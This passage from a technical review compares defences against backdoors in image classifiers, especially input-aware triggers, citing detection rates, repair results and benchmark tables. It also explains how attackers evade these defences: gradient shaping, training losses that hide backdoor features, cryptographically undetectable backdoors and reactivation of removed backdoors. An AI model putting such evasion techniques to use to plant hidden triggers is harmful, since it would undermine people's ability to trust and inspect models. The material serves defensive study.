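Topological Evolution Dynamics (TED) tracks how an image reaches its label through the classifier's layers. *TED-LaST* (2025) explains that, at each layer, TED ranks clean images by how close they are to the input and records the rank of the nearest one with the input's predicted label. Suppose the classifier labels a triggered image of a frog "airplane". In an early layer, the nearest clean images may all be frogs, and the first airplane may rank 60th. In later layers, the first airplane may rank 20th and finally first. For a genuine airplane, another airplane ranks near the top throughout. TED learns what these sequences of ranks look like for clean images and flags unusual ones.

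Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *TED++* that TED's original evaluation covered only four image attacks, including the input-aware attack. They also found that TED's AUC fell below 70% when it had fewer than 100 clean CIFAR-10 images. TED's ranking ignores absolute distance, so a triggered image may be far from every clean image in a layer and still get a normal-looking rank because its nearest neighbour is an airplane.

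TED++ adds a distance limit in each layer. It uses clean images to estimate how far a normal image lies from others of its class, and gives any image beyond that distance the worst possible rank. Le and colleagues report nearly perfect detection with five clean images per class across the attacks they tested. Like Beatrix, TED++ needs the model's activations.

### Removing suspicious regions

Nguyen and Tran describe an older detector, Neo, that covers parts of an image and looks for a change in the predicted label. Neo then uses the cut-and-paste check to confirm a suspected trigger, but input-specific triggers defeat that check. TRIM, the method in *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026), omits it. TRIM repairs the suspicious image itself and needs neither clean images nor access to the model's internals.

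TRIM uses a separate segmentation model to divide the picture into regions. It skips regions that cover more than a quarter of the picture, since these are likely to be the main object or the background. It then replaces each remaining region, one at a time, with content that fits its surroundings, and runs the classifier again. TRIM marks a region as suspicious if replacing it changes the label. Finally, it replaces all the suspicious regions in the original picture together and uses the classifier's label for the repaired version.

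On CIFAR-10, TRIM reduced the success rate of the input-aware attack from 98.12% to 16.34%. Three other defences reduced it to 21.60%, 31.40% and 47.30%. Accuracy on clean images was 86.03% with TRIM, compared with 90.56% without a defence, and TRIM's false-alarm rate was 5.06%. Some loss of accuracy is hard to avoid, because removing a frog's head from a clean image can change the model's prediction.

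Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy call input-aware triggers their most difficult case. TRIM lowered the attack success rate to 3.30% for a small fixed patch and to 2.03% for a trigger made of several separate parts. Input-aware triggers are also spread over the picture, but about one in six still worked after the repair. The classifier may accept a trigger with some pieces missing, so filling in one region at a time won't always change the label and expose the trigger. The attack success rate also counts only pictures that receive the target label, so the defence is credited with a success even if the classifier gives a repaired picture a different wrong label, such as "truck" for a frog.

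TRIM stores the regions it has examined, which saves time when they appear again. After 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, it had to fill in only about 10% of the candidate regions. The stored regions also help it recognise repeated triggers, but Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy point out that highly specific triggers are less likely to match anything stored. On larger pictures, where TRIM fills in regions with an image-generating model, the defence takes about seven seconds per picture, which is too slow for a car approaching a stop sign.

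## Can a trigger that changes with every input be reconstructed?

Neural Cleanse fails on the input-aware attack because it searches for one set of pixels that works on every image. Since 2022, several research groups have searched the network's internal features instead. Triggers that share no pixels still make the classifier give the same answer, so they may change these features in a similar way. A defender who looks for this common change needs only the model and some clean images, whereas Beatrix needs a triggered image.

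### What different triggers have in common

Imagine a late layer of a classifier with three features. One responds to eyes, one to wheels, and one to a trigger that matches its image:

| Image | Eyes | Wheels | Match | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean frog | 6 | 0 | 0 | frog |
| Clean truck | 0 | 7 | 0 | truck |
| Frog with its own trigger | 5 | 0 | 9 | airplane |
| Truck with its own trigger | 0 | 6 | 9 | airplane |
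| Frog with the truck's trigger | 5 | 0 | 1 | frog |

The two working triggers may look completely different, but both raise the match feature to 9. A defender could make the network classify any clean image as "airplane" by setting that feature to 9, without knowing any trigger. In a real network, the signal is probably spread over many features, so the change the triggers have in common would be a direction in feature space instead of a single number.

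Abad and colleagues calculate this direction from averages. If μ_clean is the average feature vector of some clean images and μ_trig is the average for the same images with triggers, the direction is

d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖

A classifier's last layer computes each label's score as a weighted sum of the features. Abad and colleagues found that moving the features along *d* raises the target label's score considerably and the other scores only a little. They conclude that a trigger can be unique in its pixels without being unique in feature space.

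Any two groups of images with different averages have such a direction between them. The direction is useful only if most individual triggers shift the features roughly along it. Abad and colleagues consider this a reasonable assumption for successful triggers. It is less natural for an all-to-all attack, where triggered images go to different labels. A defender also can't calculate *d* directly, because that requires triggered images, so trigger inversion has to find the common change from clean images alone.

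### FeatureRE: overwriting a few features

Wang and colleagues looked for such a pattern in CIFAR-10 classifiers with six kinds of backdoor, including the input-aware one. In each model, they identified the 3% of neurons that mattered most to the backdoor. Most triggered images gave these neurons a similar overall activation, regardless of the images' other content. Points that share some coordinates and vary freely on the others lie on a hyperplane, like the two images with a match value of 9 in the example.

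Their method, FeatureRE, cuts the model in two at the last convolutional layer. The first part, *A*, turns an image into features, and the second part, *B*, turns features into a label. For each candidate target label *c*, FeatureRE fits a network *F* that alters images and a mask *m* that selects features. It minimises

L(B((1 − m)·A(x) + m·t), c)

over the clean images *x*, where *t* is the average of the selected features *m·A(F(x))* across those images. This is the injection formula with features in place of pixels. It overwrites a few features of a clean image with the values that *F*'s altered images typically produce. The loss is low if this alone makes the classifier answer *c*.

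The search requires that *F* change each image only slightly, that the altered images agree closely on the selected features, and that the mask cover at most about 5% of all features. *F* is an encoder-decoder network, like the attacker's own generators, so it can change every image differently. FeatureRE reports a backdoor if the overwriting works on more than 80% of images.

Without these constraints, *F* could become an ordinary adversarial generator, like the one that Pang and colleagues trained against clean classifiers. Such a generator can push each image towards the target label in a different way, whereas FeatureRE requires a few features to take the same values for every image and override the rest. There is no proof that clean models lack such features, so the method's false-alarm rate has to be measured by experiment.

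Wang and colleagues tested FeatureRE on 20 CIFAR-10 models with input-aware backdoors and 20 clean models, using ten clean images per class. FeatureRE found 19 of the 20 backdoors and wrongly flagged one clean model. ABS, which stimulates single neurons, found three of the backdoors.

FeatureRE was less accurate on these models when it split them at an earlier layer, with 85% accuracy at the ninth convolutional layer and 95% at the last. This fits the classifier's task of checking whether a trigger matches its image. In a network of this kind, little more than averaging and a weighted sum follows the last convolutional layer, and these steps can hardly make that comparison, so the classifier must have finished it by then. At an earlier layer, the result may not yet exist as a separate feature.

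An attacker can train a model to evade the method. Wang and colleagues added a loss that ties the backdoor's features to ordinary ones, and detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65% (guessing would give 50%). Clean accuracy also fell, from 94.34% to 87.36%. They used a BadNets patch, so the test doesn't show how much clean accuracy an input-aware attacker would lose by evading detection the same way.

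### UNICORN: searching for a space in which the trigger is fixed

A warp or a colour filter changes different pixels in every picture, but it might look like a fixed mark if the picture were represented in another way. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, therefore search for the representation and the trigger together. They write a triggered image as

x̃ = Q((1 − m)·P(x) + m·t)

where the network *P* translates an image into another representation and *Q* translates it back. If *P* and *Q* leave images unchanged, this is the ordinary injection formula. The mask *m* and the pattern *t* are the same for every image, which seems to rule out input-specific triggers. But *Q* receives the whole translated image along with the mark, so it can turn the same mark into different pixels on a frog and on a truck.

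UNICORN minimises the loss L(f(x̃), c) for each label *c*. Translating an image there and back must return nearly the same image, the mask may cover at most 10% of the new representation, and the triggered image must look similar to the original. The method also uses a second mask, *m′*, to transplant features between images. It takes the selected features from a triggered image and all the others from a different clean image *x′*, and requires

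L(B(m′·A(x̃) + (1 − m′)·A(x′)), c)

to be small. In the example, this would mean moving the match value of 9 from the triggered frog to a clean truck and still getting "airplane". This requirement matters a great deal. On one network design, the reconstructed triggers worked on 94.25% of images on average with it and on 64.56% without it.

UNICORN correctly classified 92.5% of models in a test on clean models and models with WaNet backdoors. It took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse. Its developers did not test it on the input-aware attack, but two other groups later did.

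### BTI-DBF: starting from the ordinary features

The defender has clean images but no triggered ones, so it may be easier to identify the features that clean images use and examine what is left. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, do this with a method called BTI-DBF. It looks for a mask *m* that minimises

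L(B(A(x)·m), y) − L(B(A(x)·(1 − m)), y)

so that the classifier labels clean images correctly from the features inside the mask and incorrectly from those outside it. The method then trains a generator *G* to minimise

‖(A(x) − A(G(x)))·m‖ − ‖(A(x) − A(G(x)))·(1 − m)‖

with a limit on how much *G* may change the image. The generated image keeps the ordinary features of the original and differs from it as much as possible in the rest.

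Neither formula contains a target label, so the defender infers it by running the generated images through the model and seeing which label comes out most often. Because BTI-DBF doesn't repeat the search for every label, it takes about a minute for a CIFAR-10 model, less than a twentieth of UNICORN's time.

Xu, Huang and colleagues trained ten models for each attack, with different target labels, and ran every method five times on each model. On the input-aware models, BTI-DBF identified the correct target in all 50 runs, compared with 22% of runs for FeatureRE and 18% for both UNICORN and Neural Cleanse. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. BTI-DBF's accuracy fell to 22% when the researchers trained its generator without first separating the features.

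All the models in this test had a backdoor, so the test doesn't measure how often BTI-DBF would wrongly identify a target in a clean model. The defender also had 2,500 images, or 5% of the training set, compared with 100 images in Wang and colleagues' test of FeatureRE.

The label is easier to recover than the trigger. Xu, Huang and colleagues measured the distance in feature space between each method's generated images and the attacker's triggered images. It was 0.03 for BTI-DBF and 0.09 for Neural Cleanse. Neural Cleanse usually identified the wrong label, so a fairly small distance doesn't guarantee that a method has found the backdoor. BTI-DBF found changes that affect the classifier much as the attacker's triggers do, but it did not recover the attacker's generator.

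### BAN: disturbing the weights

*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) identifies a flaw in BTI-DBF's first formula, which puts no limit on the size of the mask. If *m* is 1 everywhere, the classifier can use all its features in the first term and none in the second. The formula then has a low value for any model, with or without a backdoor, and no features are left outside the mask to examine. *BAN* adds a penalty λ|m| to fix this.

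For a BadNets model, the penalty shrank the mask from a total of 8,054 to 2,259, out of a possible 8,192. The repaired method detected 18 of 20 BadNets models, up from 5. The penalty had little effect on the input-aware attack, where the mask stayed at about 7,900 and the number of detected models rose only from 19 to 20.

Xu, Liu and colleagues conclude that attacks like the input-aware one leave a more prominent trace in the features than a simple patch does. Their detection results support this claim better than their loss measurement, which is ambiguous. When the classifier used only the features outside the mask, its average loss on the input-aware model was 2.25. A classifier that guesses evenly among ten classes has a loss of 2.30, so these features may contain little information about the label.

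Their own detector, BAN (unrelated to Salem and colleagues' BaN generator), doesn't reconstruct a trigger at all. It multiplies each neuron's weights *w* by 1 + δ and its bias *b* by 1 + ξ, and chooses these small disturbances to maximise the loss on clean images:

L(f(x; (1 + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b), y)

When BAN disturbs the neurons of a clean model, the resulting errors are spread over many labels. In a backdoored model, some neurons already push predictions strongly towards the target label, and disturbing them makes the model assign that label to many clean images. This effect varied between runs, so BAN also computes the penalised feature mask and keeps only the features outside it. If the predictions then concentrate on one label, BAN flags the model. BAN never applies a trigger to an image, so making triggers non-reusable does not protect against this test.

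### Detection rates on the same models

Xu, Liu and colleagues compared the detectors on CIFAR-10 models with three network designs. For each design they used 20 input-aware models and 20 clean ones:

| Detector | ResNet18: backdoors found | VGG16: backdoors found | DenseNet121: backdoors found | Clean models flagged, all designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 60 |
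| FeatureRE | 15 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 10 of 60 |
| UNICORN | 11 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 60 |
| BTI-DBF with the penalty | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 9 of 60 |
| BAN | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 0 of 60 |

All four newer methods find input-aware backdoors that Neural Cleanse misses completely, but most of them also raise many false alarms. At these rates, if 50 of 1,000 downloaded models had an input-aware backdoor, UNICORN would find about 37 of them and also flag about 317 clean models. BAN has by far the best record, with no false alarms among 60 models, but that result is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%, and BAN's developers ran the comparison.

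FeatureRE's results differ widely between papers. It detected 95% of the models with input-aware backdoors in its developers' test and 62% here, but identified the correct target label in only 22% of runs in the BTI-DBF paper. The tests used different criteria for success, since a detector can correctly flag a model but identify the wrong target label. They also used different backdoored models and amounts of clean data.

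The newer methods also sometimes do worse than the old one. On ResNet18 models with a BadNets patch, Neural Cleanse found all 20 backdoors and FeatureRE found 14. A defender doesn't know which kind of trigger to expect, so they may have to run several detectors and deal with the false alarms from all of them.

### Backdoors that resist gradient search

FeatureRE, UNICORN and BTI-DBF all use gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Shaping*, asked why this works so well on backdoors. They measured how much a trigger can be disturbed before the model's answer changes, and found that Neural Cleanse generally detects backdoors more easily when their triggers tolerate more disturbance.

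Suppose, as a simplified example, that the trigger is one pixel and the backdoor responds to any brightness between 0.3 and 0.9. A search that starts at 0 and moves in steps of 0.1 will soon land in this range. If the backdoor responds only between 0.64 and 0.66, the same search steps from 0.6 to 0.7 and misses it. Smaller steps would help, but they would also make the search slower and more likely to get stuck outside the range.

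Zhu and colleagues narrowed the range of triggers that activate the backdoor by adding images with slightly altered triggers and correct labels to the training data. They found that a backdoor can work well without being easy to find by gradient search. The attacker only has to poison the training data, so the technique can be combined with many existing attacks.

An input-aware attacker could do the same with slightly altered copies of each image's own trigger, which would be harder counterexamples than triggers borrowed from other images. The correct trigger would then also fail more easily after smoothing or compression. BAN might be less affected than the inversion methods, since it perturbs the model's weights instead of searching for a trigger in the pixels.

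Fixed triggers can also defeat a search in feature space. *Checkerboard* (2026) tested BTI-DBF on models backdoored with a dense pattern over the whole image. The generated images were spread almost evenly over all classes, so no target label stood out. The paper suggests that BTI-DBF can't separate the pattern from the image content it overlaps. *REFINE* (2025) reports a similar problem with a picture blended faintly over the whole image, for which BTI-DBF recovered a very different trigger. So variety between images is only one of the things that make a trigger hard to reconstruct. According to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), inversion also has considerable difficulty with composite triggers.

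*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) is designed for a defender who can run the model but can't see its weights or compute gradients. The method starts with a random trigger of a known type, such as a patch, a filter or a warp, then makes small random changes and keeps those that improve the trigger's success. Early in the search, it also often accepts a worse trigger to avoid getting stuck. This works if the defender can describe the type of trigger in a few numbers. An input-aware trigger comes from two neural networks with a great many weights, and a random search would have little chance of finding those weights.

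*InverTune* (2025) applies trigger inversion to models that match images with text. It searches for a mask and a pattern, which again suits triggers that stay the same across images.

### The limit set by cryptography

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some backdoors, no efficient search can succeed if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. For other backdoors, a better search might eventually find the triggers that current methods miss.

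One backdoor construction uses a digital signature scheme, in which a secret key is used to sign messages and a public key to check the signatures. The attacker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. In a loan application, for example, the signature could be hidden in the least significant digits of the numbers. The attacker adds a component to the classifier that checks the signature with the public key and changes the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. An ordinary application will almost never contain a valid signature by chance. To activate the backdoor, the attacker signs the message part with the secret key and writes the signature into the least significant digits.

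Each trigger works for only one message, because a signature for one message isn't valid for another. An inspector who has all the weights and the public key may still be unable to produce an input that activates the backdoor, since that would require forging a signature. The inspector might still notice the component that checks signatures, because the construction hides the backdoor only from someone who can query the model but not look inside it. Reconstructing a trigger can therefore be infeasible even when the backdoor is visible.

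Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor non-replicable if someone who has seen many inputs with and without triggers, even inputs of their own choice, still can't make a trigger for a new one. The input-aware attack's non-reusability is a much weaker property, meaning only that a trigger copied from one image to another usually fails. It depends on a loss that training lowered for a sample of image pairs. That loss doesn't stop an outsider with a thousand clean and triggered images from training a generator to imitate the attacker's.

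The cryptographic guarantee is only relative to the original model, so if that model has adversarial examples, as ordinary image classifiers do, an outsider can still find them. In the basic construction, changing a single digit can invalidate the signature, so compressing a photograph would probably destroy the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes could let the trigger survive some damage.

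Another of their constructions hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple type of network with one hidden layer, whose weights are random and stay fixed during training. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure exactly but draws those weights from a distribution with a hidden structure. Telling this distribution from the honest one would require solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is hard.

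This backdoor has a universal trigger, because the attacker activates it by adding the same secret vector *k* to every input:

x′ = x + k

The construction that hides best from an inspector is also the easiest to copy, because anyone who sees one input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other and use the difference on any input. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether an attacker can backdoor a natural training procedure so that the backdoor is both non-replicable and undetectable to someone with all the weights.

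They also show that retraining may not help the customer, because an attacker can rewrite any network with one extra layer so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent doesn't change its weights.

One proposed defence needs no detection. It averages the classifier's answers over many copies of the input, each with random noise added, so a trigger much smaller than the noise has little effect on the average. The defender has to know roughly how large the trigger can be, and stronger noise also makes the classifier less accurate on clean inputs. Input-aware triggers are large enough to see, so the noise needed to mask them could reduce that accuracy substantially.

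## Can the backdoor be removed without being found?

A defender who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor can still repair it as if it did. Abbasi and colleagues list repair as a separate goal from detection, usually limited by clean data and computing power. Repair suits the input-aware attack because the defender doesn't have to recover a trigger or identify the target label. But if only 50 of 1,000 downloaded models have a backdoor, repairing all of them may reduce the accuracy of the other 950 without any benefit. A defender without triggered images also can't measure the attack success rate, so they have to use clean accuracy alone to choose the settings and decide when to stop.

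### The two treatments in the original tests

Fine-Pruning assumes that some neurons serve only the backdoor and are inactive on clean images. The defender runs clean images through the model, ranks the neurons in one layer by activity, and removes the least active first. When Nguyen and Tran tried this on their own models, clean accuracy was never much higher than the attack success rate on any of the three datasets, however many neurons they removed. Removing enough neurons to stop the attack would therefore have destroyed the model's accuracy on clean images too.

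They describe only the cutting, though, and the full method then fine-tunes the pruned model on clean images. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, tested the steps separately on an input-aware CIFAR-10 model, using 2,500 clean images:

| Treatment | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.03% | 98.35% |
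| Pruning only | 84.66% | 99.90% |
| Fine-tuning only | 93.00% | 65.85% |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 94.05% | 10.95% |

The combination did far more than either step alone. Pruning alone also failed against the seven other attacks in the same test, including a BadNets patch that still succeeded 97.22% of the time. The failure Nguyen and Tran observed is therefore weak evidence about input-specific triggers in particular.

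The other test used mode connectivity, which combines two models trained for the same task. The defender uses clean images to train a curved path between their weights, then picks a model partway along it. The position *t* runs from 0 at one model to 1 at the other. Ideally, the models along the path still classify clean images well but no longer respond to the triggers.

Nguyen and Tran joined two backdoored CIFAR-10 models in this way. The share of triggered images that missed the target label stayed close to the error rate on clean images. The largest gap was 20 points, at *t* = 0.5 with 2,500 clean images. If the clean error rate were 10% at that point, about 70% of triggered images would still get the target label. Nguyen and Tran acknowledge that neither method assumes a universal trigger, so these failures have a different explanation from that of Neural Cleanse.

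### Pruning the neurons that react to disturbance

*Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) instead chooses which neurons to cut by how sensitive they are to small changes in their own weights. The method, ANP, assumes that neurons involved in a backdoor are unusually sensitive to such changes. It searches for the changes that most increase the loss on clean images and learns a mask that suppresses the neurons responsible. The defender then cuts every neuron whose mask value falls below a threshold. Like BAN, the detector from the previous section, ANP disturbs neurons instead of testing triggers, so it does not depend on whether triggers are reusable.

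The threshold is hard to choose in practice. Zhu and colleagues raised it from the recommended 0.2 to 0.4 because they found that 0.2 failed to remove backdoors. They could tell because they had triggered images, which a customer normally doesn't have. Wu and colleagues also found in *BackdoorBench* that the settings of pruning methods strongly affect both clean accuracy and attack success.

### Unlearning changes that fool the model

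Another family of methods searches for image changes that cause errors and trains the model to resist them. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, write this as a contest between a change δ and the model's weights θ:

min over θ, max over δ: (1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ C

The inner search looks for the change, no larger than *C*, that most increases the loss on *n* clean images. The outer search adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. The defender doesn't need to know the target label, because the inner search only pushes predictions away from the correct labels.

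When the two searches were simply alternated, the attack success rate varied widely across 20 runs. One reason is that the worst change depends on the weights, so it shifts whenever they change. The method, I-BAU, estimates this shift and includes it in each update.

I-BAU still relies on a shared pattern, because its formula adds the same δ to every image. Zeng and colleagues write that they assume nothing about the trigger beyond its size. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* that the method assumes one trigger that works on any image, and so offers no guarantee against sample-specific ones. I-BAU may weaken an input-aware backdoor anyway, since it changes the weights, but it doesn't search for the kind of trigger this attack uses.

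Wei and colleagues' method, SAU, computes a separate change for each image. It keeps a copy of the original model and compares it with the one being repaired. Suppose SAU slightly alters a picture of a frog and both models classify it as an airplane. Wei and colleagues call the altered picture a shared adversarial example. It isn't shared if the original model still classifies it as a frog, or if the original classifies it as an airplane and the model being repaired classifies it as a truck.

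This distinction narrows the task. Wei and colleagues prove that if a triggered image fooled the original model and still works after the repair, it must be a shared adversarial example, provided the trigger is within the size limit of the search. The defender can therefore ignore the other adversarial examples, and training against all of them would cost more clean accuracy. For each shared example, SAU adds the loss

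−log(1 − p)

where *p* is the probability that the repaired model gives to the original model's wrong answer. At 99% the loss is 4.6, and at 1% it is 0.01. The repaired model can lower it by giving the correct label or by making a different mistake.

SAU's limit on how much it can change each pixel affects which backdoors it can remove. In the experiments, the limit was 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Tiny ImageNet, the largest change WaNet's warp makes to any pixel in a picture averages 0.348, and SAU failed to remove the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, that average is 0.172, and SAU succeeded. An input-aware trigger can't change a pixel by more than its mask value, so it is within SAU's range if the mask stays below 0.2 everywhere. The norm loss encourages this but doesn't guarantee it.

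### Fine-tuning towards flatter solutions

Ordinary fine-tuning often leaves a backdoor in place because the model already classifies the clean images well. The loss is close to its minimum and the gradients are tiny, so the weights barely move. Zhu and colleagues also found that these gradients were no larger for neurons involved in the backdoor than for other neurons. The backdoor neurons did tend to have larger weights, and the researchers' method, FT-SAM, uses this difference.

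FT-SAM is based on sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights where the loss is low and stays low when the weights change slightly. At each step, FT-SAM finds a small change to the weights that raises the loss on clean images, calculates the gradient at the changed weights, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. Even a model that fits its clean images almost perfectly can therefore receive a substantial update.

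FT-SAM disturbs each weight in proportion to its gradient times the square of its value. If two weights have equal gradients, a weight of 10 is disturbed 25 times as much as a weight of 2. Zhu and colleagues found that FT-SAM shrank the neurons with large weights most, whereas ordinary fine-tuning hardly changed them. FT-SAM uses only clean images and their labels, so it doesn't depend on what the triggers look like.

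### Before and after treatment

Zhu and colleagues compared these methods on input-aware backdoors, with triggers on 10% of the training images and clean data equal to 5% of the training set. That is 2,500 images for CIFAR-10, about 1,960 for GTSRB and 5,000 for Tiny ImageNet. Each cell gives clean accuracy first and attack success rate second:

| Treatment | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
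| None | 94.03% / 98.35% | 97.17% / 97.09% | 57.67% / 99.19% |
| Fine-tuning | 93.00% / 65.85% | 97.58% / 47.14% | 57.86% / 0.68% |
| Fine-Pruning | 94.05% / 10.95% | 97.98% / 1.36% | 49.18% / 3.75% |
| ANP | 94.06% / 11.10% | 96.20% / 1.12% | 50.62% / 0.46% |
| I-BAU | 89.91% / 8.92% | 96.03% / 1.13% | 53.96% / 1.29% |
| FT-SAM | 93.76% / 1.07% | 98.23% / 0.02% | 52.69% / 1.01% |

FT-SAM reduced the attack success rate to about 1% or less on all three datasets. It barely lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but lowered it by five points on Tiny ImageNet, where ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor just as well with no loss of accuracy. A defender couldn't have known in advance that fine-tuning would be enough there, since it left about half the attacks working on GTSRB and two-thirds on CIFAR-10.

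Wei and colleagues tested SAU and several other methods on another input-aware CIFAR-10 model, also with 2,500 clean images. They also counted how many triggered images got their correct label back:

| Treatment | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Triggered images labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.67% | 98.26% | 1.66% |
| Fine-Pruning | 91.74% | 0.04% | 44.54% |
| ANP | 91.04% | 1.32% | 86.71% |
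| I-BAU | 90.29% | 63.36% | 32.70% |
| SAU | 91.59% | 1.27% | 88.54% |

Fine-Pruning leaves the lowest attack success rate of the defenses here, but the model still gives more than half of the triggered images a wrong label other than the target. An attacker would often still get a stop sign misread, but would fail to have it read as a particular speed limit. SAU and ANP restore the correct label far more often than Fine-Pruning does.

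I-BAU's results differed widely between the two tests, with 8.92% of attacks still working in one and 63.36% in the other. Both teams used settings from *BackdoorBench*, but their backdoored models clearly differed. Wei and colleagues' model started with a clean accuracy more than three points lower than Zhu and colleagues' model, and most treatments raised it. Neural Attention Distillation, which fine-tunes a model under the guidance of another fine-tuned copy, raised it to 93.18% and cut attack success to 1.68%. Wei and colleagues' model may not have finished learning, which would make its backdoor easier to remove. Even Neural Cleanse, used as a repair method, reduced attack success to 0.76% on this model, but left it at 98.98% on Zhu and colleagues' model. A single figure for any of these methods is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work on another input-aware model.

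On Tiny ImageNet, SAU reduced attack success from 98.85% to 0.33%, while clean accuracy fell from 57.45% to 54.11%. ANP reduced attack success to zero, but clean accuracy fell to 35.39%, a 22-point loss that few customers would accept. ANP still gets 88.4 out of 100 on a popular combined score, which adds points for lower attack success and subtracts them for lost accuracy.

Models trained on Tiny ImageNet are harder to repair in general. The 2024 version of *BackdoorBench*, which covers 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence, reports that most defences did considerably worse on it than on the three other datasets, which have smaller images or fewer classes. Treated models also gave triggered images their correct label less often when a dataset had more classes. These comparisons aren't fully independent of each other, because Baoyuan Wu and Shaokui Wei co-wrote *BackdoorBench* and the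 papers that introduced SAU and FT-SAM.

### Does a sharp loss surface make removal easier?

Wu and colleagues also measured how quickly a model's loss rises when its weights change. They calculated the curvature of the loss from 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, once with clean images and once with triggered ones. If the weights move a distance *d* in a direction with curvature λ, starting from a minimum, the loss rises by about

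½ · λ · d²

A move of 0.1 raises the loss by only 0.01 if the curvature is 2, but by 1 if the curvature is 200. Wu and colleagues found that the loss surface of most backdoored models is fairly flat for clean images. For triggered images, it can be very sharp if the triggers are input-specific, as in the input-aware attack, ISSBA and WaNet. With several universal triggers, it was even flatter than for clean images, although the BadNets patch was an exception.

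A sharp surface suggests that a small change in the weights could disable the backdoor. The results for ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 from Zhu and colleagues offer a rough check:

| Attack | Surface for triggered images | Attack success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Sharp | 1.26% |
| BadNets patch | Sharp | 1.70% |
| Input-aware attack | Sharp | 65.85% |
| ISSBA | Sharp | 90.04% |
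| Faint wave pattern (SIG) | Flat | 5.74% |
| Patch optimised for the model (TrojanNN) | Flat | 35.50% |
| Low-frequency pattern (LF) | Flat | 93.89% |

Both groups include backdoors that nearly vanish and others that hardly change. ISSBA survived fine-tuning on Tiny ImageNet as well, with a 92.08% success rate, while the input-aware backdoor disappeared there.

Sharpness alone may not predict well whether a backdoor can be removed, because it describes what happens when the weights move in the steepest direction. Fine-tuning follows the gradient on clean images, which need not point that way and is tiny. ANP and FT-SAM deliberately disturb the weights, so they are more likely to remove a fragile backdoor, but FT-SAM also removed most of the backdoors with flat surfaces. Wu and colleagues say that the link between sharpness and performance needs more study.

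### How much clean data a treatment needs

Zhu and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 test on the input-aware model with different amounts of clean data:

| Clean images | Attack success after fine-tuning | Attack success after FT-SAM | Clean accuracy after FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10.44% | 0.93% | 94.22% |
| 2,500 | 65.85% | 1.07% | 93.76% |
| 500 | 69.51% | 0.81% | 93.12% |

FT-SAM worked with 500 images, or 50 per class, while ordinary fine-tuning needed 5,000 to have much effect. Zeng and colleagues report that I-BAU can remain effective with only 100 clean images, although their claim is about backdoors in general. The ANP and SAU results above used 2,500 images on CIFAR-10. In these tests, the clean images came from the same collection as the training data, but a customer's own photographs may differ more from that data.

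The share of training images that the attacker poisons also affects how well the backdoor can be removed. Wu and colleagues varied this share from 0.1% to 10%. For ordinary fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and two related methods, the attack success rate after treatment first rose with the share and then fell sharply. In one attack they examined closely, the model trained with 5% poisoned images already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning changed it little. With 10%, the model classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed it much more. The input-aware models in the tables above all had triggers on 10% of their training images, so an attacker who used fewer might produce a backdoor that is harder to remove. ANP and I-BAU worked fairly well at every share, except against a few attacks.

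### Reactivating a removed backdoor

A low attack success rate after treatment means that the original triggers no longer work. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) introduces a measure of how much of the backdoor remains in a treated model, and reports that the backdoor often remains but is inactive. The attacker can adjust the trigger until it works again. The paper gives versions of this attack for attackers who have the model's weights, those who can only query the model, and those who have to prepare the trigger on a different model.

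*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion. It proposes testing repaired models by tuning them again to see whether the backdoor returns, and describes an attack that reactivates the backdoor using only queries. Further tuning is a realistic concern because customers often adapt a repaired model to their own tasks.

*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) compares its own pruning method, IMS, with FT-SAM and SAU on GTSRB, testing how well each prevents an attacker from reactivating the backdoor. The attacker can query the treated model without limit, sees its output probabilities, and computes a separate extra change for each triggered image. SAU resisted reactivation best, while IMS and FT-SAM were about equally vulnerable. IMS kept the reactivated attack below 50% success in half of the cases.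 The model treated with SAU assigned fewer of the altered images to the target label, but the three methods differed little in how many they classified correctly.

Reactivation can succeed even if no backdoor survived. The attacker searches for a new change to each image, and such a search can also fool a model that never had a backdoor, as the generator from Pang and colleagues did. Reactivation rates therefore need to be compared with success rates on clean models under the same limits on queries and image changes.

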